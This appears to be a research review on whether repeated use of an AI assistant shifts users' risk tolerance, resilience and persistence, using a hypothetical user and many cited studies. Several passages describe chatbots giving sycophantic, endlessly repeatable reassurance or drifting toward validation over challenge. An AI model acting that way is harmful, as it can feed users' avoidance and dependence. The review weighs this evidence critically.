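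It isn't clear that comfort works this way. In Kirk's trial, the extra appeal of warm replies shrank over four weeks, but people can tire of a tone and still act on the advice. Influence may even grow at first, as a new user's trust rises before any habituation sets in. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice every day for five days. With each session, they felt closer to the model (*d* = 0.19) and became a little more willing to take its advice (*d* = 0.08). Everyone used an AI, so the study cannot show how much of this the conversations caused.

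Hanna's assistant is also only one influence on her. Li and colleagues point out that other advisers and outside events affect what a conversation leads to, and that a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. If her friends pushed back harder as she became more timid, undoing 4% of the accumulated change each day, *r* would fall from 0.99 to 0.95 and the ceiling from 1 SD to 0.20 SD. Seeing a colleague happy after moving to a small firm might also undo months of caution, while news that the firm had gone bankrupt would reinforce it.

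### The user's next choice

Hanna's friends can only push back if she still talks to them. The best evidence on this comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, which reports two experiments on path dependence, the influence of past experience on later choices. Participants said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had originally preferred a human.

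One likely reason is that the AI was better company than people expected. Afterward, people who had wanted a human but got an AI thought AI gave about as much emotional support as those who chose AI had expected. People who had wanted a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than they had hoped. A close friend would probably have compared better with the AI, so the result may exaggerate how easily people turn away from those they know.

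The month-long experiment, which uses data from the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, gives some idea of whether this lasts beyond a single chat. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Over the month, the share who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and 9.5 points among those free to discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics. Because the topics were assigned at random, the difference between these groups is good evidence that personal conversation caused the shift.

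People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to prefer AI at the end of the study. That link is weaker evidence, since someone who shares more distress will receive more validation. All of these were stated preferences, collected while the habit of daily use was still fresh, and nobody checked whether participants later called their friends less.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar drift. Over the five days, people in two of their three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In the third group, where the model drew on a questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand, people remained as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. This suggests that the drift depends partly on the assistant's design.

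Media researchers call this kind of loop a reinforcing spiral. People choose what to watch or read partly because of their interests, and what they encounter changes those interests and their later choices. Li and colleagues apply the idea to assistants, where a user's next question may partly reflect earlier replies. They stress that spirals do not always escalate.

The formula shows when they would. Suppose that Hanna consults the assistant more as she changes, so that after a shift of 1 SD she would use it twice as much. If the change so far is *x*, the next day's push is *b*(1 + *x*), and the new total is

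*rx* + *b*(1 + *x*) = (*r* + *b*)*x* + *b*

This is the original model with *r* + *b* in place of *r*. With *b* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.99, the sum is 1 and the ceiling disappears. The change reaches 0.90 SD after 90 days and keeps growing unless something outside the model stops it. With *r* at 0.90, the same feedback raises the ceiling only from 0.10 to 0.11 SD. Such a spiral is therefore dangerous mainly when changes already fade slowly. Feedback could also weaken the change, if Hanna felt reassured and had less to ask about.

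### Differences between users

Suppose that one user in ten has an *r* of 0.99 and the others have an *r* of 0.90. After 90 days, the first group has shifted by 0.60 SD and the others by 0.10 SD, for an average of 0.15 SD. A trial that reported only the average would make the effect look small and evenly spread.

Averaging across users could hide the effect of an assistant that reinforces each user's existing leaning. Under the formula, if *r* is 0.99 and the assistant nudges timid and bold users in opposite directions by 0.01 SD a day, the gap between them would grow by about 1.2 SD in 90 days.

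In a study described by Li and colleagues, adolescents' social media use went along with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Luettgau and colleagues, who studied AI assistants, checked whether their average results hid harm to individuals. Between about 6% and 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, but the rates were similar whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but it is little evidence of how an assistant affects a vulnerable person who uses it every night.

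### Passing emotion and lasting capability

So far the model has tracked one quantity, but a reply can affect a person's mood and their abilities differently. Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, propose a model that separates the two. The user's state before conversation *k* is *s*ₖ = (*e*ₖ, *c*ₖ), where *e* is passing emotion and *c* is lasting capability. Capability has four parts: regulating emotions, coping actively with problems, making decisions one endorses as one's own, and feeling connected to other people. The state then changes according to

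*s*ₖ₊₁ = Φ(*s*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *ε*ₖ)

where *d* is the conversation, *ε* is whatever stress life brings before the next one, and Φ is the rule that turns all of this into the user's next state. Regulation and coping are close to resilience, and the part about decisions overlaps with decision style. Risk tolerance has no place in the model.

Wang and colleagues use the term "comfort trap" for conversations that improve the user's mood while gradually reducing their capability. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each day's chat lifts Hanna's mood by 0.10 SD, and half of any lift fades by the next day. The same chat lowers her ability to cope by 0.005 SD, one-twentieth the size of the lift in mood, but 99% of that loss remains the next day. After 90 days, her mood is 0.20 SD higher and her coping is 0.30 SD lower. If she then stops using the assistant, the lift in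 mood is gone within a week, while nearly all of the loss in coping remains.

The researchers present their model as an illustration. They leave Φ unknown and have not fitted the model to any data, so it can't show whether the comfort trap is common or happens at all. The same equation would also allow the opposite outcome, in which reassurance gives Hanna the courage to ring her sister and she becomes better at handling quarrels.

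Scores taken during conversations cannot show the long-term effect on users' capability. Two assistants could have conversations that look identical and earn identical ratings, yet it is logically possible that users' capability rises after talking to one and falls by the same amount after talking to the other. To find out which was happening, researchers would have to measure users' capability later. In a sample of 91 papers on emotional-support chatbots and AI companions, none had done so, judging by their titles and abstracts.

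## Risk tolerance

Suppose that in January Hanna would have joined a firm with up to a 15% chance of failing within two years. In July she gets another job offer, from a firm with a 10% chance of failing in that time, and turns it down. Her refusal alone doesn't show that her risk tolerance has fallen, because she could have arrived at it in at least three ways.

She may still think the firm has a 10% chance of failing and still be willing to accept 15%, but have said no because her assistant suggested waiting. She may now think the chance is 20%, which is more than she was ever willing to accept. Or she may still think it is 10% but now be willing to accept only 5%. Her risk tolerance has changed only in the last case.

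Her reason for declining the offer affects what she does next. If she was following the assistant's advice, she might accept the next offer when she decides alone. If she overestimated the danger, looking at the firm's accounts might change her mind. If she has become less willing to bear risk, neither deciding alone nor seeing the accounts would help much, and she might also grow more cautious about her savings or about moving to another city.

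### Four common measures

Economists often measure risk tolerance with lottery choices. In one version, people choose between a 75% chance of $10 and a guaranteed payment that rises in steps from $0 to $10. The gamble is worth $7.50 on average, so someone who switches to the guaranteed payment at $6 gives up $1.50 of expected winnings for certainty. Because the researcher states the odds, a lottery mostly avoids the problem of people disagreeing about how risky the gamble is.

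Psychologists more often ask people about themselves. For the general risk question, people rate how willing they usually are to take risks on a numbered scale. The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) has 30 items about particular risks, such as "Moving to a city far away from your extended family", which people rate from 1 to 7. The items cover areas such as investment, health, recreation and social life, so the scale can identify someone who goes rock climbing but avoids disagreeing with their boss.

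The fourth measure is a game, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Each press of a key inflates a balloon on a screen and adds a penny to a temporary bank. The player can collect the money at any point but loses it if the balloon bursts. More pumps mean more risk-taking. In a common version, the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, so a player who plans to stop after *n* pumps wins on average

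*n*(1 − *n*/128) pence

This is highest at 64 pumps. Someone who always stops at 30 is being cautious at a cost of about nine pence a balloon.

### How well the measures agree

The four don't seem to measure the same disposition, since people who pumped the balloon more are mostly no more likely to choose the gambles or describe themselves as bold. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and 109 of them took the whole set again six months later. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people.

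The table gives the main results for self-ratings, reports of risky habits such as smoking, and behavioural tasks, including lotteries and the balloon task. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that is not random error.

| | Self-ratings | Risky habits | Behavioural tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
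| Correlation between two tests six months apart (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average correlation with other measures of the same kind (Frey and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Average correlation with other measures of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Behavioural tasks do worst on every row. Frey and colleagues found that the tasks ranked people almost as inconsistently as random numbers would, and that their average correlation with self-ratings was only 0.06. Random error does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, since Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. The tasks may measure different things. The balloon game also tests how people learn from a burst, while a lottery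 tests whether they can work out an average. If AI users pumped a balloon less, that would not show that they had become more timid about changing jobs.

Combining many questions gives a more reliable measure of risk tolerance. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from all 39 measures, much as intelligence researchers extract one from many kinds of test. The factor drew mainly on self-ratings and habits, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.85 with their scores six months later, which suggests that it reflects a disposition.

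However, a high correlation over time shows only that people have kept roughly the same order of risk tolerance. If six months with an assistant made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not change, and researchers could detect the shift only with a comparison group.

### How noise hides a small change

Random error also makes real effects look smaller, because it spreads people's scores out and so increases the SD that researchers divide by. If the true effect is *d*, a measure with reliability *ρ* will on average show an effect of

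*d* × √*ρ*

If an assistant actually lowered users' risk tolerance by 0.10 SD, a typical self-rating would show a drop of about 0.08 SD, and a typical behavioural task would show about 0.05 SD. A study using the task would therefore need roughly two and a half times as many people to detect the effect as a study using the self-rating.

The problem is much worse for a single person. If Hanna took a typical self-rating in January and July, the difference between her scores would have an SD of about 0.9 even if she hadn't changed. With a typical behavioural task, the SD would be about 1.2. She therefore couldn't use either test to find out whether her assistant had made her timid.

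This seems to favor self-ratings, and there is some evidence that they are also closer to the way people use assistants. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked 254 people to describe two risky dilemmas from their own lives and choose between a bold and a cautious AI reply to each. To someone considering an expensive retraining, one reply recommended going ahead without hesitation, while another suggested treating the change as a controlled experiment. People's DOSPERT scores predicted which kind of advice they preferred, but their choices in lotteries with real money did not. (The same pattern held for the riskiness of the advice that 54 models gave, so gambles like the one Ouyang and colleagues used may be a poor guide to what a model will advise.)

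But self-ratings can also mislead. Someone who has heard from an assistant for months that valuing stability is wise may start to describe herself as careful while making the same choices as before. A convincing study would need both a good questionnaire and a record of what people did.

### Experiences that last for years

Experience can have a lasting effect on how much risk people take. The best-known evidence is Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression babies* (2011), which used surveys of American household finances from 1960 to 2007. People who had lived through poor stock market returns reported less willingness to take financial risks and were less likely to own stocks. Those who did own stocks invested a smaller share of their money in them. The comparison controlled for age, survey year and household characteristics. Recent returns had stronger effects than distant ones.

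This is closer to a cumulative effect than anything in the research on assistants, because each person's exposure built up over a lifetime and the differences lasted for years. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (2025), a review of research on recessions, wars, disasters and other shocks, also concludes that these affect attitudes to risk.

It is much less clear what changed, because the people who had lived through bad returns were also more pessimistic about future returns, and pessimism alone would lead them to avoid stocks even if they were just as willing to bear risk. In the lecture *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise*, Malmendier (2021) says people acted as if the outcomes they had lived through were more likely to happen again than they really were, even when they knew the true odds. That sounds like a change in how likely a loss feels, but someone who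 knows the odds and still avoids the gamble is hard to distinguish from someone who has become less tolerant of risk.

In *What makes depression babies different* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2024), some participants invested through a simulated market crash, while others learned about the crash from graphs. The researchers then measured how much risk everyone took, what they expected of the market (paying them for accurate predictions), and their risk preferences. Those who had invested through the crash took less risk afterwards, but the researchers detected no accompanying change in expectations or preferences.

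Something must have changed, so at least one of the measures probably missed it. Across participants, risk-taking was related to measured preferences but not to expectations, which slightly favors preferences as the explanation. The standard tests are noisy, so finding no change in preferences is weak evidence that there was none.

One reason to be careful about applying this to Hanna is that the effects of experience are often narrow. In the American surveys, poor bond returns made people less likely to own bonds, and Malmendier's review *Experience Effects in Finance* (2021) lists this narrowness among the field's main findings. If assistants worked the same way, an assistant's caution about Hanna's job might not change how she invests, and premise 4 would mostly fail.

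The review also finds that experience effects barely respond to information about events people have not lived through, and Lejarraga's graphs had less effect than experiencing the crash. An assistant's reply is more like the graphs, because it describes a risk without causing the reader to lose money.

A reply could still affect which experiences people have. If Hanna turns down every small firm, she never finds out whether she would have been happy at one. Psychologists call a related pattern the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too, so it never learns they are safe. Cautious advice might preserve a mistaken fear in the same way, but this is a guess, and no study seems to have tested it.

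### Pension choices after AI advice

The clearest evidence that AI advice changes how much financial risk people take comes from *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each person divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, from one that protected the money invested to some very risky funds. They then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choices. A small bonus depended on how the final portfolio did in a simulation.

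The researchers had given the same product information to two OpenAI models in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 60% of the money into high-risk products, and GPT-4o recommended 20%. Each participant saw one of these recommendations, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it.

This design avoids a problem with Luettgau's trial, where some people who "followed" the advice might have done the same thing anyway. Here, any difference beyond chance between the two groups must come from the advice. To measure it, the researchers placed every portfolio *p* on a line between the conservative recommendation *C* and the aggressive recommendation *A*:

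position = (*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) / |*A* − *C*|²

Each letter stands for a list of eleven percentages, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The conservative recommendation scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1. After adjusting for people's starting scores, the two groups' final scores differed by 0.37, so the difference in their choices was about 37% of the difference in advice.

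People who saw the aggressive recommendation held about 14 percentage points more of their money in high-risk products than those who saw the conservative one. Their portfolios had higher expected returns and larger swings in value, but the return for each unit of risk did not detectably improve. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no clear difference.

After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and those who did adopted about half of the recommended adjustment on average. Across all participants, including those who made no change, the average was 41% of the recommended adjustment. Many of those who moved least wrongly thought that their own portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation. More than a quarter of participants believed this, and it was true for 3%.

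The experiment shows a change in a single decision. It can't show whether participants' general risk tolerance changed, because that was measured only once, after the decision. Participants made their final choice with the recommendation in front of them, in a session of about 20 minutes, and none came back later to choose without it.

There is weak evidence that the advice did not change people's general willingness to take risks. If it had worked by changing that willingness, adjusting for their answers to the question about it should have shrunk the advice's apparent effect. Adjusting for these answers and several other characteristics moved the estimate only from 36.8% to 36.4%. However, this check is indirect and relies on a single noisy question, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

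The experiment also can't show whether consulting an AI makes people more cautious than deciding alone, because everyone in it got advice. On average, the conservative recommendation led people to take less risk, and the aggressive one led them to take more. The direction of the shift depended on the model, and both models came from the same company.

A single decision can affect how much risk a person takes for years, even if they don't become more cautious. People tend to leave their pension choices alone, so if Hanna chose a cautious portfolio on an assistant's advice, she might still have it twenty years later.

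### Robots that encourage risk

Experiments with robots come closer to testing a general habit of taking risks, because they use the balloon game instead of a specific investment. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) had 180 psychology students play the game alone, beside a silent robot, or beside a robot that urged them on. The robot that urged them on, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a player stopped before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

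Students with the encouraging robot pumped about 20% more than those in the other two groups. They burst more balloons but also earned more, as the formula predicts for people who would otherwise stop too soon. The statistical test for pumps probably overstates the certainty, because it assumes that people differ much less than they usually do in this game. But a separate comparison of earnings also favored the encouraged group, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke.

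Students with the encouraging robot did not see themselves as bolder. Straight after the game, they rated their general willingness to take risks at 4.9 on a scale up to 7, compared with 5.4 for those who had played alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the students, the number of pumps was almost unrelated to self-ratings. The simplest reading is that people pumped more because the robot kept telling them to. But half an hour of any activity is unlikely to affect how people answer a question about their general character, so the result doesn't rule out a small change in risk tolerance.

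Students playing alone pumped less after a balloon burst, while those with the encouraging robot did not. If a machine's encouragement stops people from learning from losses, its effect could outlast the advice. But students beside the silent robot showed no clear drop either, and the encouraging robot spoke right after each burst, so its students may just have been doing what it asked.

A second experiment with the balloon game, *Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (2022), used a small humanoid robot to encourage players and varied how much they touched it. Touch increased risk-taking. A chatbot has no body, so this is weak evidence about assistants. Both experiments also encouraged people to take risks, whereas the worry about comfort is mostly that it makes people more cautious. Hanoch and colleagues note that they can't say whether a robot could make people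 take less risk.

### Risk-taking after months of AI use

No published study seems to have measured people's unaided risk-taking before and after months of using an AI assistant. The pension and robot experiments each lasted a single session. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment over weeks, or brought participants back to choose without the machine.

In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, a chat with an ordinary assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and the effect was larger among people who used AI tools at least once a week. This is slight evidence against the idea that regular use makes people more likely to have their leanings reinforced, which would predict a smaller effect among regular users. But regular users differ from other people in many ways, and the experiment tested how people responded to a chat, not how they chose without one.

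A longer study would also have to account for people's preferences in advice. Fish and colleagues found that bolder people tend to prefer bolder replies, so bold users may keep using an assistant that encourages them and drop one that doesn't. After six months, the users of a cautious assistant could be more timid than the users of a bold one even if neither assistant had changed anyone's risk tolerance.

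## Resilience and persistence

Researchers can observe Hanna's resilience only once something has gone wrong, whereas they can test her risk tolerance on any day by offering her a gamble. While her job is secure and she is on good terms with her sister, she will probably feel fine even if she copes badly with trouble. *The Frequent Stressor and Mental Health Monitoring-Paradigm* (Kalisch, Köber and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats resilience as an outcome, meaning that a person stays mentally healthy, or recovers quickly, during and after adversity.

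They give the example of two students who both develop moderate symptoms of depression during their first two years at university. The first has moved to a distant, expensive city, made no friends, lost her boyfriend and failed important exams. The second has also lost her boyfriend but has had no other major difficulties. The first student is more resilient, because it took much more adversity to give her the same symptoms.

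### Measuring resilience

To put a number on this, Kalisch and colleagues propose asking everyone in a study, every few months, about recent life events, daily hassles and symptoms. The researchers then work out how severe people's symptoms usually are at each level of stress. A person's stressor reactivity is

*P* − *M*(*E*)

where *P* is the person's symptom score, *E* is their exposure to stressors, and *M*(*E*) is the score that is normal in the sample at that exposure. If people with ten recent stressors normally score 8, and Hanna has had ten and scores 11, her reactivity is 3 and she is coping worse than expected. If assistants weakened resilience cumulatively, this score would rise over months of use, relative to a comparison group, and stay higher after people stopped.

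Measuring exposure to stressors is especially important in research on assistants, because an assistant's comfort may change that exposure. If Hanna turns down the risky job and avoids her sister, she meets fewer stressors and may well feel better. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* (2024) warns that researchers who recorded only her mood could mistake this for resilience. Kalisch and colleagues also note that people may not report events that didn't bother them. If months of validation led Hanna to count more of her day as hassles, her recorded exposure would rise, and she would look more resilient with the same symptoms.

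Many trials use a questionnaire instead. On the Brief Resilience Scale, people rate six statements, such as "I tend to bounce back quickly after hard times", from 1 to 5. The scale is quick to complete, but it measures how well people believe they bounce back, as *New norm values of the brief resilience scale (BRS)* (2024) points out. An assistant that kept telling Hanna how well she was coping might raise her score without changing how she copes.

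*The role of acute stress recovery in emotional resilience* (Notebaert, Harris et al., 2024) compared two measures of resilience by upsetting 57 students in a laboratory. The students had three minutes to solve anagrams, some of them impossible, while a camera filmed them and a rigged display ranked them in the bottom 10%. They had been told that other students would see recordings of poor performances. The researchers then measured how much of the distress had gone after the students had a five-minute break and learned that nobody would see the video. Recovery correlated at 0.29 with the Brief Resilience Scale, a questionnaire, and at 0.45 with a score adjusted for past adversity. Adding the questionnaire to the adjusted score did not improve the prediction of recovery.

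This favours the adjusted score, but the sample was small, and the score correlated at −0.86 with the students' raw symptoms because past adversity explained only about a quarter of the differences in symptoms. Unless researchers measure adversity well, such a resilience score is mostly a reversed symptom score.

### How comfort could weaken resilience

Suppose Hanna dreads ringing her sister, and her assistant tells her she needn't call until she feels ready. Her dread lifts, which makes her more likely to put off the next difficult call too. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, where people repeat a behaviour because it removes something unpleasant. Hanna also doesn't learn that the call would have been awkward for ten minutes and then fine, and she gets no practice at bearing the awkwardness.

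Therapists know this pattern well from anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Someone who fears that the stove is on may ask a partner to confirm that it is off, feel better, and need to ask again an hour later. Asking is a safety behaviour, something a person does to prevent a feared outcome. It maintains the fear because the person never learns that nothing would have happened without it. In exposure and response prevention, a therapy for OCD, patients face what they fear without checking or asking for reassurance.

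*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that chatbots may undermine therapy for these disorders because their reassurance is always available, easy to repeat and potentially sycophantic. A chatbot will keep answering the same question after a partner would have tired of it.

The evidence that this happens with AI is much weaker than the theory. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (2026) describes a single patient. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, surveyed 53 people with OCD and 591 without it. Patients with more severe symptoms were more careful when they sought reassurance, but the symptoms could as easily be the cause of this behaviour as the result. For cases like Hanna's headaches, *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital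 health inequality* (2026) concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria, in which searching for health information increases a person's anxiety.

The timing of reassurance also matters. Wang and colleagues, whose model separates passing emotion from lasting capability, say that acute or uncontrollable stress calls for validation, but that repeated reassurance can prolong depressive rumination. A kind reply that could help Hanna on the evening of the quarrel could harm her after three months of brooding. The mechanism also works only if the replies make avoidance easier, and the models in van Nuenen's study often recommended an honest conversation with the partner, which is closer to exposure than to avoidance.

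### Does some adversity help?

If people need practice at bearing distress, those who have had very little practice should cope worse. Seery, Holman and Silver's *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010) followed a national sample for several years and found roughly this pattern. People who had lived through some adversity reported better mental health and well-being than people who had lived through either a lot or none. They were also the least affected by recent adverse events, which comes closer to measuring resilience.

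Other researchers have looked for this curve and not found it. In *Introducing two types of psychological resilience* (2021), people who had been through more stressful events had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, and a curve fit the data no better than a straight line. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* (2018) also reports no benefit from moderate adversity. *Sensitization or inoculation* (2021) reports one result in the opposite direction. In one of its two American samples, ongoing stress was most strongly associated with neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, among people who had faced moderate adversity early in life.

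By contrast, *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* (2023), a review that also covers research on humans, describes the evidence for a curve as more robust. It cites Seery's sample of 2,398 people and a later study that found a similar curve in responses to pain.

Even if the curve is real, it is weak evidence about the effects of assistants. Hardship wasn't randomly assigned, so people who report none may differ from others in ways that also affect how they cope. The hardships were also major life events, which an assistant doesn't protect Hanna from. At most it spares her small discomforts, such as an awkward call, and nobody knows whether these build resilience in the same way.

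### Giving up after ten minutes of help

There is better evidence on persistence, which differs from resilience but also involves putting up with difficulty. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 Americans in total.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar during the first twelve. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right. The second experiment repeated this with 667 people, with some improvements,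 and the third gave 201 people reading comprehension questions instead.

The table shows the results for the last three problems, after the researchers had excluded some participants.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
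| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first row is not trustworthy because of how the researchers excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, the exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group but 43 of the 163 in the control group. The researchers therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with the more able members of the control group.

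If all the excluded people had failed all three final problems, including them would give solve rates of roughly 55% with earlier AI help and 54% without, eliminating the gap. That is the extreme case, but it isn't absurd, since anyone excluded for a low score had solved at most two of the first twelve problems.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen. It disappeared at the same point as the AI group's, so losing a sidebar could not explain the result.

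With these changes, the effect on solving fell from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily have been due to chance. The difference in skipping was clearer in the reading experiment, at 0.42 SD, though answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips there. The average of the second and third experiments, weighted by size, is an increase in skipping of about 0.17 SD, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

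### Who gave up

In the second experiment, the drop in persistence was mostly among people who used the AI to get answers. In the AI group, 61% said they had used it this way, and they skipped 13% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification skipped 5%, and those who said they hadn't used the AI skipped 7%, the same as the control group.

People chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is not. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparisons may not be causal. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which is some evidence that they were alike. However, those who said they hadn't used the AI went on to solve 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Having access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions,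 so they were probably more able or more determined from the start, in ways that didn't show on the easy problems. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less patient to begin with.

It is also unclear how much of the skipping reflects lower persistence. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, independent of ability. But the control group had just practised on eleven or twelve fraction problems, while many in the AI group had practised on few. Someone who finds a problem harder has more reason to skip it, even if they are just as willing to make an effort.

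The researchers suggest two other explanations. After seeing an AI finish a task in seconds, people may feel that doing it themselves takes too long. People who never struggle through a problem also may not learn what they are capable of. Both explanations would apply to Hanna's quarrel as well as to fractions, but the experiments did not test either.

### Support that helps people cope

Support can also speed up recovery, which is part of resilience. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a single chatbot session, typically about 20 minutes long, or surveys alone. Among those who answered a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey-only group, a difference of 0.70 SD. After about a month, the difference was 0.26 SD. It shrank because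 the survey-only group was catching up while the chatbot group kept its gains, so the chatbot seems to have helped people recover sooner.

But besides soothing users, this chatbot asked about the breakup, looked for a harsh belief such as "I'm not good enough", went through the evidence for and against it, and helped the user imagine other explanations. Some users found its directness uncomfortable. The researchers gave the model separate instructions for each stage because, they say, a model that has to validate and challenge at the same time tends to fall back on validation. The trial is therefore evidence for support that includes some discomfort, which Hanna's assistant may not offer unless she asks.

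The control group had no conversation, so a purely comforting chat might have worked just as well. People in the chatbot group also saw their distress score, which could have affected their later answers. The breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average, so few people were at their most distressed. A change in disposition would require the chatbot's users to cope better with their next breakup, and nobody has checked whether they would.

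The effects of a single session don't usually last. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of twelve single-session digital programmes for depression, in which nearly all helped immediately but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

### Trials of resilience apps

Apps that try to build resilience over several weeks have had modest results at best. Von Boros, Schäfer and colleagues' *resiLIR HCP* (2026), the trial with the most suitable measure, tested a six-week online programme with 234 health workers in Germany. Its main outcome was stressor reactivity. The researchers found no clear effect on stressor reactivity or Brief Resilience Scale scores when they compared everyone assigned to the programme with everyone on a waiting list.

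Reactivity improved among the 45 people who did enough of the exercises and gave usable data, but their advantage over the waiting-list group was no longer clear three months later. Randomisation also no longer protects this comparison from bias, because people who keep up an online course may be coping better anyway. Almost a third of those assigned to the programme never opened it.

This trial is relevant to assistants because its programme included something close to nudges toward comfort. In one exercise, participants reviewed the past week for times when they might have criticised themselves less, taken an easier route or asked someone for help. There was no sign that these nudges lowered resilience. The plausible effects on reactivity ranged from an improvement of 0.28 points to a worsening of 0.08. However, many participants did few of the exercises, and a programme that teaches self-compassion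 differs from an assistant that agrees with its user.

Weber, Lorenz and Hemmings (2019), in *Improving Stress and Positive Mental Health at Work via an App-Based Intervention*, analysed 532 employees of six European companies who spent four weeks either using an app called Kelaa or waiting for access to it. Stress fell more and well-being rose more in the app group, but self-rated resilience rose about equally in both groups, and by the sixth week both averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had excluded 137 people who were assigned the app but never used it, so even the benefits for stress and well-being are somewhat uncertain.

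The rise in the waiting group shows why studies without a control group are hard to interpret. *Changes in Resilience Following Engagement With a Virtual Mental Health System* (Graziani, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) followed 3,272 users of Ginger, a mental health service that employed the researchers. Self-rated resilience rose by 0.77 points on a 40-point scale, but the study had no untreated group, so the same rise might have happened without Ginger. Reviews that pool many trials also disagree. *Effectiveness of and Mechanisms of Change* (2026) cites one that found small to moderate gains in self-rated resilience from digital programmes, one that found none, and a recent one by Schäfer and colleagues that found small gains.

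If weeks of deliberate training barely change resilience, the incidental comfort an assistant gives probably won't change it easily either. This argument is weak, though, because people abandon resilience apps quickly but may use an assistant every day for years.

### From ten minutes to a trait

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so nobody knows whether the effect they measured lasts even an hour. To become a lasting trait, it would first have to persist until the person next used an AI.

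In the simple model of accumulation, the total effect depends heavily on how much of the change remains from one day to the next. Suppose each day's help increases skipping by 0.17 SD. If a tenth of the accumulated change remains the next day, the total never exceeds 0.19 SD, however long the person keeps using the AI. If nine tenths remains, the total approaches 1.7 SD, and a typical daily user would eventually give up more readily than about 95% of people did before they started using AI. That seems implausibly large for daily users, so most of the effect probably either fades overnight or weakens with repetition.

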